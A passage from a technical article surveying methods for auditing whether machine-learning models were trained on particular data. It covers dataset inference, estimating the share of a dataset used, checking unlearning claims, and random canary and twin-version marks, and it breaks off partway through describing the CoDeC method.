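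If the sets differ, fine-tuning can create the difference the auditor is looking for. Suppose a writer's published books are polished and her drafts are rough. Fine-tuning on some of the books teaches the model their style, so its continuations of the other books may shift more than its continuations of the drafts, even if the developer never trained on any of the books. Zarzecki and colleagues found the same weakness in dataset inference based on probabilities. Auditing an older model, which can't have trained on the books, would reveal at least some of this bias.

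The same applies when another model wrote the query dataset, though Xiong and colleagues did not test this case. If GPT-4 wrote the query dataset and people wrote the calibration set, a target trained on other GPT-4 answers could shift more on the query dataset even if it was never trained on that dataset. The calibration set should then contain GPT-4's answers to similar questions.

#### Access to fine-tuning is shrinking

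Xiong and colleagues estimate that auditing GPT-3.5 costs about $156 per dataset, but the OpenAI fine-tuning service they used is closing. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, so auditors at those organizations can't use CatShift on its models. Active customers can train models until January 6, 2027, after which nobody can start a new job, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The software company Tessl noted in 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's.

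The provider also controls the outputs and could defeat the test by adding enough noise to hide the shift, but this would make the model much worse. Xiong and colleagues added random noise to a fine-tuned model's scores for possible next tokens. The p-value stayed below 0.1 until the noise more than doubled the model's perplexity, from 23 to 55.

### Watching how context changes single words

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that needs neither reference models nor fine-tuning. It prompts the target model for the next token in a document twice, once with the document alone and once after excerpts from three other documents in the same dataset. The excerpts usually help the model predict the token correctly if it wasn't trained on the text, but if it has memorized the text, they more often disturb a prediction that was already right.

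The score is the share of changes that make a correct guess wrong. In one passage from the training data, context corrected 2 guesses and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer patent, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09. Only about 10% of tokens change, so Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions in each document where its text overlaps with the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 requests.

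On 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from later ones with an average AUC of 0.952. But the unseen data differed from the training data in date and sometimes in kind, as in one comparison between forum posts and school mathematics problems. Lau and colleagues consider random splits of one source unsuitable for their purpose because they define the score as a measure of how similar a dataset is to the training data. A dataset could therefore score high because the model was trained on similar text, even if the model never used that dataset.

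The method worked poorly on commercial models. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, it did not clearly separate datasets they had probably trained on from data from 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. The auditor must also be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

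### Choosing a text-only audit

| | Reference models | CatShift | Context changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the target | Ordinary answers | Answers before and after fine-tuning | Answers that the auditor can begin |
| Other data or models needed | Models that never saw the query dataset | Unseen data of the same kind | Unseen data of the same kind |
| Reported cost | 4 to 18 hours on one A100 chip per dataset, then under half an hour per target | About $156 per dataset for GPT-3.5 | Up to 3,200 requests per dataset |
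| Tested on | Fine-tuning data | Pretraining data | Pretraining data |
| Main weakness | Misses partial use and has no set error rate | Mistakes a difference in kind for use, and needs a fine-tuning service | Measures similarity to the training data, and failed on current commercial models |

Reference models are suited to testing an accusation that a rival fine-tuned a model on a published set of questions and answers. The auditor needs no unseen data and can reuse the reference models on any number of target models. Zhou and colleagues still detected use of the dataset when the answers were reworded with GPT-4o and when the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was changed.

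CatShift is the better-supported method for pretraining data if the auditor can fine-tune the target model and has calibration data from the same source as the suspect data. A writer who has only a few dissimilar drafts, or who can't fine-tune the model, would do better to ask an arbiter to obtain the token probabilities.

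## Estimating the share used and checking a claimed removal

A verdict of "used" or "not used" fits poorly when a developer trained on only part of a dataset. In *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran two yes-or-no audits, one of them dataset inference for classifiers, on models trained on different shares of a dataset. Both audits were right when a model was trained on all of the data or none of it. For shares in between, the verdict could be "used" for a model trained on 50% of the data and "not used" for one trained on 60%. The share can also matter in court because, as Tong and colleagues point out, fair use in US copyright law depends partly on the "amount and substantiality of the portion used".

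The same problem arises when someone claims to have removed data from a model. Machine unlearning, which edits a model instead of retraining it, may work only partly, so the hospital that left needs to know how much its scans still influence the model.

### The query dataset as a mixture

If the developer used only some of the query dataset, the dataset's scores are a mixture of members' and non-members' scores, as in the dilution formula for the KS distance. Let ρ be the share of items that score like non-members, so the share used is 1 − ρ. A calibration set is enough to test whether ρ is below 1, but to estimate ρ, the auditor also has to know how members score.

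The simplest estimate uses only the means. Suppose the target model's average confidence is 0.96 on scans it certainly trained on, 0.88 on calibration scans and 0.94 on the departed hospital's scans. Then

ρ = (0.96 − 0.94) / (0.96 − 0.88) = 0.25,

so the consortium used about 75% of the hospital's scans. If the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each set has 1,000 independent scans, the 95% range around this estimate is about 65% to 85%. With only 100 scans from the hospital, it widens to between 50% and 100%.

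Distribution shift also biases the estimated share. If the hospital's newer scanner raises confidence by 0.02 whether or not the model was trained on the scans, the estimate rises by 25 percentage points, and a consortium that used none of the scans would appear to have used a quarter of them.

### Correcting a count of members

Tong and colleagues apply the same idea to membership inference on single items. Counting the items that a membership rule flags gives a biased estimate, because the rule also flags some non-members and misses some members. If the rule flags a share s of the query dataset, a share t of members and a share f of non-members, the corrected estimate is

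share used = (s − f) / (t − f).

In the earlier example with a confidence threshold of 0.97, 65% of training scans and 35% of unseen scans passed. If 53% of the hospital's scans pass, the estimated share is (0.53 − 0.35)/(0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60.

To find t and f, the auditor trains one or more imitation models on random halves of the query dataset, mixed with other data. The auditor knows which query items each imitation model was trained on, so doesn't need a separate set of known members. However, the auditor must know the training algorithm and have the other data.

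Tong and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on 21 different shares of a dataset, from 0% to 100%. At the share where the method did worst, its average error was 0.05 to 0.18 with one imitation model, depending on the classifier and the images, and 0.01 to 0.07 with 42 models. Uncorrected counts with one model had errors of up to 0.48. In a separate test, the corrected estimate's error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 when the developer picked images by how informative they were instead of at random, because informative images are easier or harder to recognize as members.

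The correction works badly when the membership signal is weak, because dividing by t − f magnifies noise. For a language model that has seen its training text once, a rule might flag 52% of members and 48% of non-members. With 1,000 independent passages, the estimated share would then have a standard error of about 0.4 from chance alone. To narrow the 95% range to plus or minus 0.1, the auditor would need about 62,500 passages.

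The share used is easier to estimate for fine-tuned language models. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on different shares of 50 books published in 2023. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.06 when the model was trained on all of the text and 0.17 when it was trained on none of it, which is the case that matters most to an honest developer.

### Estimating the share without held-out data

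Training an imitation of a large image generator can take over 1,500 hours on an A100 chip. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, avoid this and need no calibration set or known members either. Their method has four steps:

1. Use another image generator to redraw each query image in the same class and with roughly the same layout. The new images serve as non-members.
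2. Pass each original query image through the other generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. The originals then carry the same fine-grained artifacts as the redrawn images.
3. Compute several membership scores for both sets on the target model, and train a classifier to combine them into one score per image.
4. Compare the two histograms of this score and estimate how much of the query dataset the non-members can explain.

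The generator in step 1 must be a different type of model from the target. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in steps, while autoregressive models predict it piece by piece, as a language model does with text. A diffusion model finds it unusually easy to predict an image redrawn by another diffusion model, so the image would look like a member. When Łapacz and colleagues used the same type for both, the estimated shares fell far below the true ones.

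One approach to step 4 is to scale down the non-members' histogram until it fits under the query histogram. Suppose 50% of the non-members have low scores, 40% medium and 10% high, and the query images are split 30%, 35% and 35%. The low scores set the limit, because 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Non-members can therefore make up at most 60% of the query dataset, and the estimated share used is 40%.

This is an underestimate if some members also have low scores. If the members are split 10%, 30% and 60%, the query histogram in the example is exactly what a developer who used half the images would produce. The estimate is right only if there is a range of scores where non-members occur and members don't. (Łapacz and colleagues state this condition the other way round, but their formula requires this version.)

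They tested five generators trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 query images and true shares from 10% to 100%. These are the average errors in the estimated share, with the range across four ways of carrying out step 4:

| Target model | Type | With real unseen images | With redrawn images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAR-XL | Autoregressive | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| RAR-XXL | Autoregressive | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
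| VAR-24 | Autoregressive | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| VAR-30 | Autoregressive | 0.04 to 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| DiT-RF | Diffusion | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.28 |

The redrawn images work nearly as well as real ones for the autoregressive models. The method is useless for the diffusion model, since an auditor who always answered 55% would have an average error of 0.25.

In 15 of the 20 comparisons by Łapacz and colleagues, the average error was slightly higher with the autoencoder in step 2 than without it, although they credit it with removing most of the error that the redrawn images introduce. The results also depend on how strongly the generator alters each image. On the two models where they varied this setting, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.22. An auditor who doesn't know the true share can't tell which setting is best.

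They did not test a share of zero, reasoning that dataset inference already covers that case. But dataset inference needs the held-out data that this method is meant to replace. Any difference between the redrawn and original images that is unrelated to training would count as use, so an estimate of 10% or 20% is not evidence that the developer used any of the dataset. The method took 42.5 minutes on an A100 for RAR-XXL, which makes it practical for estimating how much of a dataset a developer used once other evidence has shown that they used some of it.

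### Statistical Membership Inference

Sun and Wei use the mixture model to check removals. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), compares features, the numbers that the network computes internally for each item. The auditor collects features for known members, known non-members and the items that the developer claims to have removed, then looks for the ρ at which a mixture of the first two groups best fits the third.

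The basic version matches covariances, which describe how widely the features spread and how they vary together. If μ stands for a group's average features and Σ for its covariance matrix, with m for members, n for non-members and u for the removed items, the mixture model predicts

Σᵤ = ρΣₙ + (1 − ρ)Σₘ + ρ(1 − ρ)(μₙ − μₘ)(μₙ − μₘ)ᵀ.

The last term accounts for the extra spread from mixing two groups with different averages. SMI picks the ρ between 0 and 1 that makes the predicted matrix closest to the observed one, which only requires solving a cubic equation.

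Covariances alone can be ambiguous. If members and non-members have the same spread, the first two terms don't depend on ρ, and the last is the same for ρ = 0.25 as for ρ = 0.75. The auditor then can't tell whether a quarter or three quarters of the influence is gone. Sun and Wei instead argue for going beyond covariances because small samples make them unstable.

Their second version, SMI-M, uses a kernel, as the maximum mean discrepancy does, to turn each item's features into a vector that also reflects the shape of the distribution. If m, n and u are now the average vectors of the three groups, the best estimate is

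ρ = (u − m)·(n − m) / ‖n − m‖²,

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. With a single number per item and no kernel, this is the formula for means again.

The auditor bootstraps the removed items and reports the 5th to 95th percentile range of ρ to show how much the estimate depends on the particular items. This range does not account for the randomness of training or any mismatch between the three groups.

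An outsider can rarely run SMI. A writer, for example, has no list of texts that a commercial model certainly trained on and no access to the model's features. In the hospital's case, one of the remaining hospitals could run it, since it has the shared model and its own scans are known members. But both those scans and the non-members must resemble the departed hospital's scans apart from their use in training, so the auditor has two baselines to match instead of one.

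#### Results

Sun and Wei trained image classifiers, then removed 5% or 10% of the training images by retraining from scratch without them, so the true ρ was 100%. They audited the retrained models across 12 combinations of model, image collection and share removed. Estimates of ρ ranged from 90% to 94% with SMI-M and from 78% to 91% with the covariance version. LiRA, a strong membership inference method, classified between 79% and 90% of the removed images as non-members.

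LiRA's figures, though, are raw counts that lack the correction Tong and colleagues introduced. A membership rule that wrongly flags 10% of unseen images as members would classify only 90% of the removed images as non-members, even after a perfect removal. And because the true value was 100% every time, an estimator that always returned 92% would have done as well as SMI-M.

Estimates for other removal methods do vary, but nobody knows the true values:

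| Removal method | SMI-M's estimate of ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining without the images | 90% to 94% |
| Scrub: training the model to depart from its old predictions on the removed images | 62% to 78% |
| Further training on the remaining images only | 55% to 69% |
| Fisher: altering parameters according to their estimated importance | 33% to 45% |

The order is plausible because further training on the remaining images doesn't directly target the removed ones. The auditor should compare an estimate with the value for unseen data rather than with 100%, since a developer whose model scores 92% may have removed everything.

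SMI-M is also sensitive to the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how far apart two items can be and still count as similar. Sun and Wei set it to the median distance between items. On one retrained model, the median gave 90%, half the median gave 78%, and a quarter gave 24%. Someone who chose the bandwidth after seeing the results could make a complete removal look like a failure. The auditor also needs about 20 removed items per class for a stable estimate. SMI-M takes only a few seconds once the features are available, while training a single imitation model took 41 minutes.

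### Why a failed detection does not prove removal

A membership test can fail to detect the removed items simply because it is weak. Sun and Wei give another reason, which would apply even to a strong test. Auditors tune such tests to separate members, whose loss training has lowered, from non-members, which were not used in training. Many removal methods deliberately raise the loss on the removed items, so these may end up in a part of the feature space where neither group lies. A test with only two labels, "member" and "non-member", will often label them "non-member", although their features do not resemble those of unseen data.

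Suppose that after the removal, the model's average confidence is 0.88 on unseen scans and 0.60 on the departed hospital's scans. A membership test that looks for high confidence won't flag the hospital's scans. But an outsider could infer from the unusually low confidence that the model once trained on them, and so identify which patients were in the data.

Sun and Wei support the argument with an upper bound on the test's error. Besides the usual terms, the bound contains √(D/2), where D is the logarithm of the largest ratio of a feature value's frequency in the data used to tune the test to its frequency among the removed items. If that ratio is 2, this term alone allows an extra error of 0.59. But an upper bound only shows how large the error could be, so it doesn't prove that the removed items' features are distributed differently from those in the tuning data. Sun and Wei's main experiments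 can't show this either, because after full retraining the removed images are ordinary unseen images.

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for methods that remove text from language models, distinguishes under-unlearning, where the loss on the removed text stays too low, from over-unlearning, where it becomes abnormally high. It detects both by comparing how well a membership score separates removed text from unseen text on the unlearned model and on a model retrained without the removed text. An AUC of 0.1 is as revealing as one of 0.9, since an outsider only has to reverse the score. An auditor checking a removal should therefore use a two-sided test, even though a one-sided test is better for detecting use.

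Averages can also hide items that the model still retains. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that auditing randomly chosen items underestimates how much information remains after a removal, because the most vulnerable items are rare.

### Does the mixture model survive this argument?

The argument also undermines SMI. The mixture model assumes that the removed items lie between members and non-members, but the formula still returns a number if removal has pushed them outside that range. In the earlier example, with means of 0.96 for members and 0.88 for non-members, a mean of 0.60 for the removed scans gives ρ = 0.36/0.08 = 4.5. SMI-M would cap this value at 1, which would indicate complete forgetting.

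With several features, even ρ = 1 can be misleading, because the removed items may still differ from non-members. Suppose members average (0, 0) on two features, non-members (1, 0) and removed items (1, 3). Without a kernel, the formula gives ρ = 1, because it measures only how far the removed items have moved in the direction of the non-members and ignores the difference of 3 on the second feature.

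Sun and Wei acknowledge that the assumption can fail. When they faked a removal with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model, ρ was far above 10. Capping ρ at 1 would have hidden this, so an auditor should always compute the uncapped value too. They also report that the mismatch left after fitting ρ is usually around 0.1 on normalized features, and take this as support for the mixture model. But that mismatch means little unless it is compared with the mismatch for unseen data. If it is much larger for the removed items than for an equally large set of unseen items, the auditor should reject the mixture model instead of reporting ρ.

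Even when the model fits, ρ means something different for a removal. If a developer trained on 40% of a dataset, each item was either used or not, and ρ = 0.6 is the share not used. After an edit, ρ = 0.6 could mean that 60% of the scans no longer influence the model at all, or that the influence of every scan has fallen by about 60%. The average confidence is 0.912 in both cases. The difference is large for the patients, because in the first case 40% of them are as exposed as before.

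*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes testing whether the model's internal representations of the removed items are statistically dependent on one another, rather than placing those items between two other groups. Training on a set of items creates this dependence, which should disappear if the removal worked. Scans from one hospital may be dependent even without training because they share a scanner, so this check also needs a baseline from similar unseen data.

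### Testing the removal procedure

An auditor with enough access can test the developer's removal procedure itself rather than a single edited model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeat training and removal many times. Each time, they pick a random half of a pool of candidate images, train on it along with the rest of the data, and then remove it. The model never sees the other half. The auditor guesses from the finished model which images were removed and which it never saw. If the guesses are right more often than chance allows, the removal left a trace. Both halves come from the same pool, so distribution shift can't cause a false alarm.

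The result is a lower bound on ε, a measure of how far the edited model can differ from one that never saw the data. Any outcome can be up to e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other, so if ε is zero, no test can tell them apart. A high bound disproves a claim of thorough removal at 95% confidence, but a low one doesn't confirm it.

One common removal method trains the model to do worse on the removed items and then fine-tunes it on the rest. On a language model trained on Shakespeare, its bound was 0.17, which means the remaining traces were almost undetectable. The bound for fine-tuning alone was 16 on the same text, so the test could find traces there. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the bounds for the two methods were 79.5 and 81.5, which rules out any meaningful guarantee. But both methods left the model with an accuracy of 59% on the removed photographs and 53% or 54% on test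 photographs, and an audit based on accuracy might well dismiss that difference. A developer can't rely on a removal method just because it passed a test on other data.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that holds only under certain conditions. One of them, which adjusts the parameters using the curvature of the loss, had a bound of 142.5 on CIFAR-100, the highest in the study. Its guarantee assumes a loss function with a single valley, which neural networks don't have. For another method, which limits the size of the parameters and adds noise, the bound stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. Either the method removes data far better than guaranteed, or the test is too weak to detect what remains.

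The departed hospital couldn't run this audit on its own, because the audit requires dozens of rounds of training and removal. The consortium could run it, or an arbiter could require the consortium to hand over its code and data.

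## Setting calibration data aside at random before publication

Distribution shift cannot distort Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit of removal procedures, because the model's training images were chosen at random. A writer cannot control what a developer trains on, but she can choose at random what to publish. One objection to the audits described so far implies that she must do this to prove anything about a large commercial model.

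### A false positive rate nobody can measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, start from what an accuser has to show a judge. A model's high confidence on a book is evidence that it trained on the book only if a model that never trained on it would rarely be that confident. The audit's false positive rate is therefore the share of models trained without the book that it would flag. To estimate this rate, someone has to train such models and audit them.

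The rank test with 19 calibration models does roughly this for the hospital's classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is impossible for a large commercial system, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training even if they did.

Auditors usually estimate the false positive rate by testing the one model they have on other texts it never saw. This estimate can differ greatly from the rate at which the audit would wrongly flag the book across models trained without it. Suppose such a model has a loss on the book of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. An audit that returns "used" for any loss below 0.5 would wrongly accuse half of the developers who trained without the book, even though its false positive rate on the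 other unseen texts would be zero.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how a developer could use a membership test's errors to challenge it in court. These tests often flag items the model was not trained on because they closely resemble a training item. The developer can run the accuser's own test on a set of such items and show the judge the errors.

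Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual calibration sets because they differ from the audited data in date, subject and quality. They add that comparing texts from just before and after the end of training helps only owners who published in those few weeks. If the developer copied the source a year earlier, the audit also finds nothing, even though the model trained on the source's older articles.

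Unpublished drafts would also be a flawed calibration set even if they matched the final text in quality, because publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The resulting model will still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", so the audit will wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book, even though the name was drawn at random.

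### What held-out data can answer

Researchers who rely on identically distributed held-out data have a good reply to the first part of the objection. They don't need to know how other models would behave, because their p-value, like the shuffling test's, comes from the choice of items. If the published and held-back passages are a random split of one pool, a model's odd response to one passage causes no bias, since that passage was equally likely to be published or held back.

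Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning in a test they consider sound. The owner draws one item at random from n alternatives and publishes it. Later she ranks all n by the model's loss. For any model that is independent of the draw, the probability that the published item is among the k lowest is at most k/n.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It is about whether the owner chose the calibration items at random, and whether the published items influenced anything else in the training data. Drafts fail the first test because they weren't set aside at random. A random split of a writer's essays passes it, but can still fail the second if other sites quote and discuss the published half.

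Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to meet both conditions. An owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in the code of a web page, where crawlers will read it but visitors won't see it. If she concludes that a model was trained on the page only when it ranks the real string in the top 1% of all the strings she might have drawn, her false positive rate is 1%. Or she can watermark her text by using a random key to label part of the vocabulary "green" and favoring green words. A model trained on the text becomes slightly more likely to produce them. In one example, a passage that would contain about 9 green tokens by chance contains 28. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 10¹⁴.

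They also accept as evidence a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. This needs no preparation, because a long passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model would almost never produce it by chance. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming that all continuations are about equally likely. If the passage is widely quoted, though, the model may have learned it from the quotations.

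### Twin versions and a coin toss

Random choice can also protect a whole dataset. Before publication, the owner makes two nearly identical versions of each item. She tosses a coin to decide which one to publish and keeps the other secret as part of her calibration set. Later she runs both versions of every item through the target model and counts the pairs in which the published version has the higher membership score.

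If the model is independent of the coin tosses, the published version in each pair has a probability of one half of scoring higher. This holds even if the model scores one version far above the other in every pair, because each version was equally likely to be published.

Suppose a photographer publishes 1,000 images this way, and the published version wins in 560 pairs. If the model had not been trained on her images, she would expect 500 wins, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 = 15.8. The result is 60/15.8 = 3.8 standard deviations above 500, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00008.

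A sharper camera can't produce this result, because both versions of an image are equally sharp. Related images invalidated the p-value when the auditor treated twenty scans of one patient as independent, but they don't invalidate it here, because the tosses are independent even if the images are related.

Partial use is still harder to detect. At a significance level of 0.05, the photographer needs 527 wins. If training on an image gives its published version a 56% chance of winning, she detects full use 98% of the time. If the developer used only half of the images, the expected share of wins falls to 53% and the detection rate to 59%.

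The test shows that the coin tosses influenced the model, but not necessarily that the developer copied the photographer's own files. Reposted copies of her images carry the same marks, so a developer who trained only on those copies would also get a verdict of "used". But reviews and discussions of the images contain no information about which version she published, which removes most of the Harry Potter problem. This protection is weaker for text, because anyone who quotes a sentence also copies its published wording.

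### From coin tosses to a working audit

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) built an audit on this principle that works with any membership score. For each image, they compute a faint pattern, then add it to make one version and subtract it to make the other. They choose the pattern that makes the two versions as different as possible to a standard image network without changing any pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The owner doesn't need to know what labels the developer will use or what the model is for.

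For text, a paraphrasing program writes two sentences with the same meaning as the original, and the owner publishes one of them.

To score an image on a classifier, the auditor sends 16 randomly altered copies of it and measures how certain the averaged answer is. This works even if the classifier returns only labels, because its labels for the altered copies tend to agree more when it trained on the image. For a language model, the score is the loss, so the auditor needs grey-box access. The secret version may look like a training item, as Rezaei and Liu's neighbors did, but the audit uses only the order of the two scores in each pair.

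#### Stopping early

Testing one pair of images takes 32 queries, so the owner wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. She can't recompute an ordinary p-value after every pair and stop when it drops below 0.05, because with enough checks it will often drop that low by chance.

Huang, Gong and Reiter instead test the pairs in random order. After each test, they compute a confidence interval for the number of wins in all N pairs, including those not yet tested. Their method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every interval contains the true number. The owner stops and concludes that the dataset was used when the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold T.

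A false positive then requires either that an interval misses the true number, or that the true number reaches T by luck. The probability of the second event is at most

(e^(r − 1) / r^r)^(N/2), where r = 2T/N.

If T is large enough to keep this at or below p − α, the total false positive rate is below p. The experiments used p = 0.05 and α = 0.025.

For 1,000 pairs, these settings give T = 562, so the photographer's 560 wins would not be enough, despite a p-value of 0.00008. The formula is a loose bound, and the exact binomial probability would give the same guarantee with T = 532. An owner who can test every pair should do so and use the simple count, which requires 527 wins.

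#### Results

In the main experiments, one owner supplied 10% of a classifier's training images. The table shows how many pairs the audit tested, on average, before it detected that the data had been used.

| Image collection | Pairs available | Pairs tested, with confidences and true labels | Pairs tested, with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5,000 | 1,100 | 2,325 |
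| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5,000 | 95 | 300 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 10,000 | 140 | 670 |

The audit detected use in all 20 runs of every setting and never reported use when the developer had used none of the images. Marking the images lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Huang, Gong and Reiter estimate that the queries would cost from several dollars to about a hundred dollars at commercial prices.

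The audit is less likely to detect use of a smaller dataset if the model memorizes little. When the auditor had neither confidences nor true labels, and 500 images (1% of the training set) were marked, the audit detected use in 8 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and in all 20 on CIFAR-100. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes a competing method, tested the framework with a small contribution from each owner and concludes that auditing in such cases remains a major challenge.

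Huang, Gong and Reiter also fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 short texts, of which 1,000 were marked. They detected use in every run, needing 287 to 389 pairs after one pass over the data, depending on the kind of text, and 12 after three passes.

They could not afford to test the method on pretraining, but they expect it to work there because large models memorize training data. That is doubtful for an owner with little text, since a single pass over trillions of tokens leaves only a weak trace of her data. If the published version won 51% of the time, she would need about 15,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detection. The false positive guarantee would still hold, so the risk is that the test would miss that her data was used.

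#### What a developer can do about it

A developer who knows about the marks can try to stop the model from memorizing them. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100:

| Countermeasure | Accuracy of the model | Detections in 20 runs, with confidences and true labels | Detections in 20 runs, with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.3% | 20 | 20 |
| Stopping after 20 passes instead of 80 | 67.1% | 20 | 3 |
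| Adding strong noise to the training images | 62.1% | 20 | 6 |
| Limiting and blurring each training step (differential privacy), medium noise | 64.1% | 20 | 2 |
| The same, more noise | 59.3% | 18 | 0 |

Each countermeasure that hid the data from the less informed auditor lowered the model's accuracy by at least seven percentage points. Another countermeasure, returning the same answer to any two almost identical queries, failed because the auditor sends randomly cropped copies, which no longer match pixel by pixel.

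#### Proving it to someone else

A judge can't rely on the owner's word about which versions she kept secret, because she could invent them after seeing the model and choose ones that it scores badly. Huang, Gong and Reiter therefore advise her to deposit a cryptographic commitment to both versions before publication. This fixes the versions without revealing them. The same commitment should determine the order in which she tests the pairs, so that she can't pick a favorable order.

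These steps don't show that the tosses were fair. A dishonest writer could always publish the wording to which other language models assign a higher probability, and the target would probably assign it a higher probability too. An arbiter can prevent this by tossing the coins after receiving the commitment.

The departed hospital could have used this method if it had marked its scans before joining the consortium. If the removal was complete, the versions it shared should win half of the pairs. As in other removal checks, the test should be two-sided.

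### A shared mark for image generators

The twin method needs a score for each version of an image, but a commercial image generator may return only pictures. *SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks a collection so that the mark shows up in the pictures a model generates after fine-tuning on the collection.

The owner chooses one canary image, in their case a picture of fruit, and blends its coarse structure into every image in the collection. A Fourier transform splits an image into smooth, large-scale variations (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). If X is one frequency component of the original and V is the same component of the canary, the published image has

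X + 0.02·M·(V − X),

where M is 1 at the lowest frequency and falls smoothly toward 0 as the detail gets finer. The published image thus moves at most 2% of the way toward the canary. This takes 0.39 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. The owner then trains a small classifier, the verifier, to tell marked images from their originals.

To audit a generator, the owner requests 30 images using ordinary captions and averages the verifier's scores. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold, the owner concludes that the dataset was used for training. Ho and colleagues set this threshold halfway between the average scores of two models they trained, one on the original images and one on the marked ones.

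They tested two versions of the Stable Diffusion generator on a collection of Pokémon images, with four ways of preparing the training data. The verdicts were right 94.8% of the time on average. Rewriting all the captions or redrawing every training image with another generator had no effect. Accuracy was lowest, at 58.5%, or barely better than guessing, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with randomly cropped, flipped and recolored training images.

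#### No coin toss, no guarantee

SpectralCanary lacks the twin method's guarantee because the owner makes no random choice that the audit can later compare with the alternatives. Its false positive rate depends on how honest generators score, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't know. A threshold based on one model of each kind doesn't show how much honest models vary.

Ho and colleagues also offer a one-sided KS test that compares the 30 scores with scores from models trained without the mark. The p-value accounts for chance variation in the pictures a generator produces, but not for differences between generators trained without the mark. With 300 reference scores, a gap of about 0.23 between the two cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level. In the experiments, the reference models had trained on the same collection without the mark, but a real suspect model may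 have trained on quite different pictures. The researchers say that a real audit would need a broader range of reference models, and that a positive result is not proof on its own.

An owner could add the missing guarantee on false positives by drawing the canary at random from 100 candidates and recording the draw with an arbiter. At the audit, she would train a verifier for each candidate and use it to score the suspect's pictures. By the ranking argument of Zhang and colleagues, a test that required the real canary to rank first would have a false positive rate of 1%. She would need 100 verifiers but no additional generators.

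### What the owner gives up

None of these marks help with data that are already public. A writer can mark her next book, but for her earlier books she must either show that the model reproduces them word for word or use a calibration set and defend the claim that it matches them.

The owner also has to publish something other than the original. A photographer may accept a pattern she can barely see, but a hospital may not want one in scans that doctors read, and few novelists would publish a machine's paraphrase. A novelist could write two wordings she likes equally well for each of a thousand sentences, then flip a coin for each to decide which to publish. However, the smaller the difference between the versions, the weaker the signal. She must also keep the rejected wordings secret, as with drafts.

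Ordinary data cleaning can erase a mark by accident. A crawler that keeps only visible text drops a canary hidden in a page's code, and paraphrasing text before training removes much of the difference between two wordings. SpectralCanary's mark is harder to remove without knowing the canary. The strongest attack Ho and colleagues tried badly damaged the quality of the generated pictures before it erased the trace. But a developer who learns the canary and the blending settings can subtract the canary almost exactly.

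## How often the verdicts are right and how to report one

Most disputes are about data that nobody marked before publication, so the auditor has to rely on a calibration set or a substitute for one. Zarzecki and colleagues measured how often such audits are right by applying three methods to 25 language models with known training data. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference pools membership scores and compares the query dataset with unseen data. Zhao and colleagues' method generates its own calibration text. A third method, CoDeC, uses no calibration data.

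### CoDeC

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It needs grey-box access and has four steps:

1. Run each text in the query dataset through the target model and record the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of it, run the model again, and record the new average for the original text only. Leave out its first ten tokens, where the switch between texts affects the result.
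3. Count the text if the added context lowered the average.
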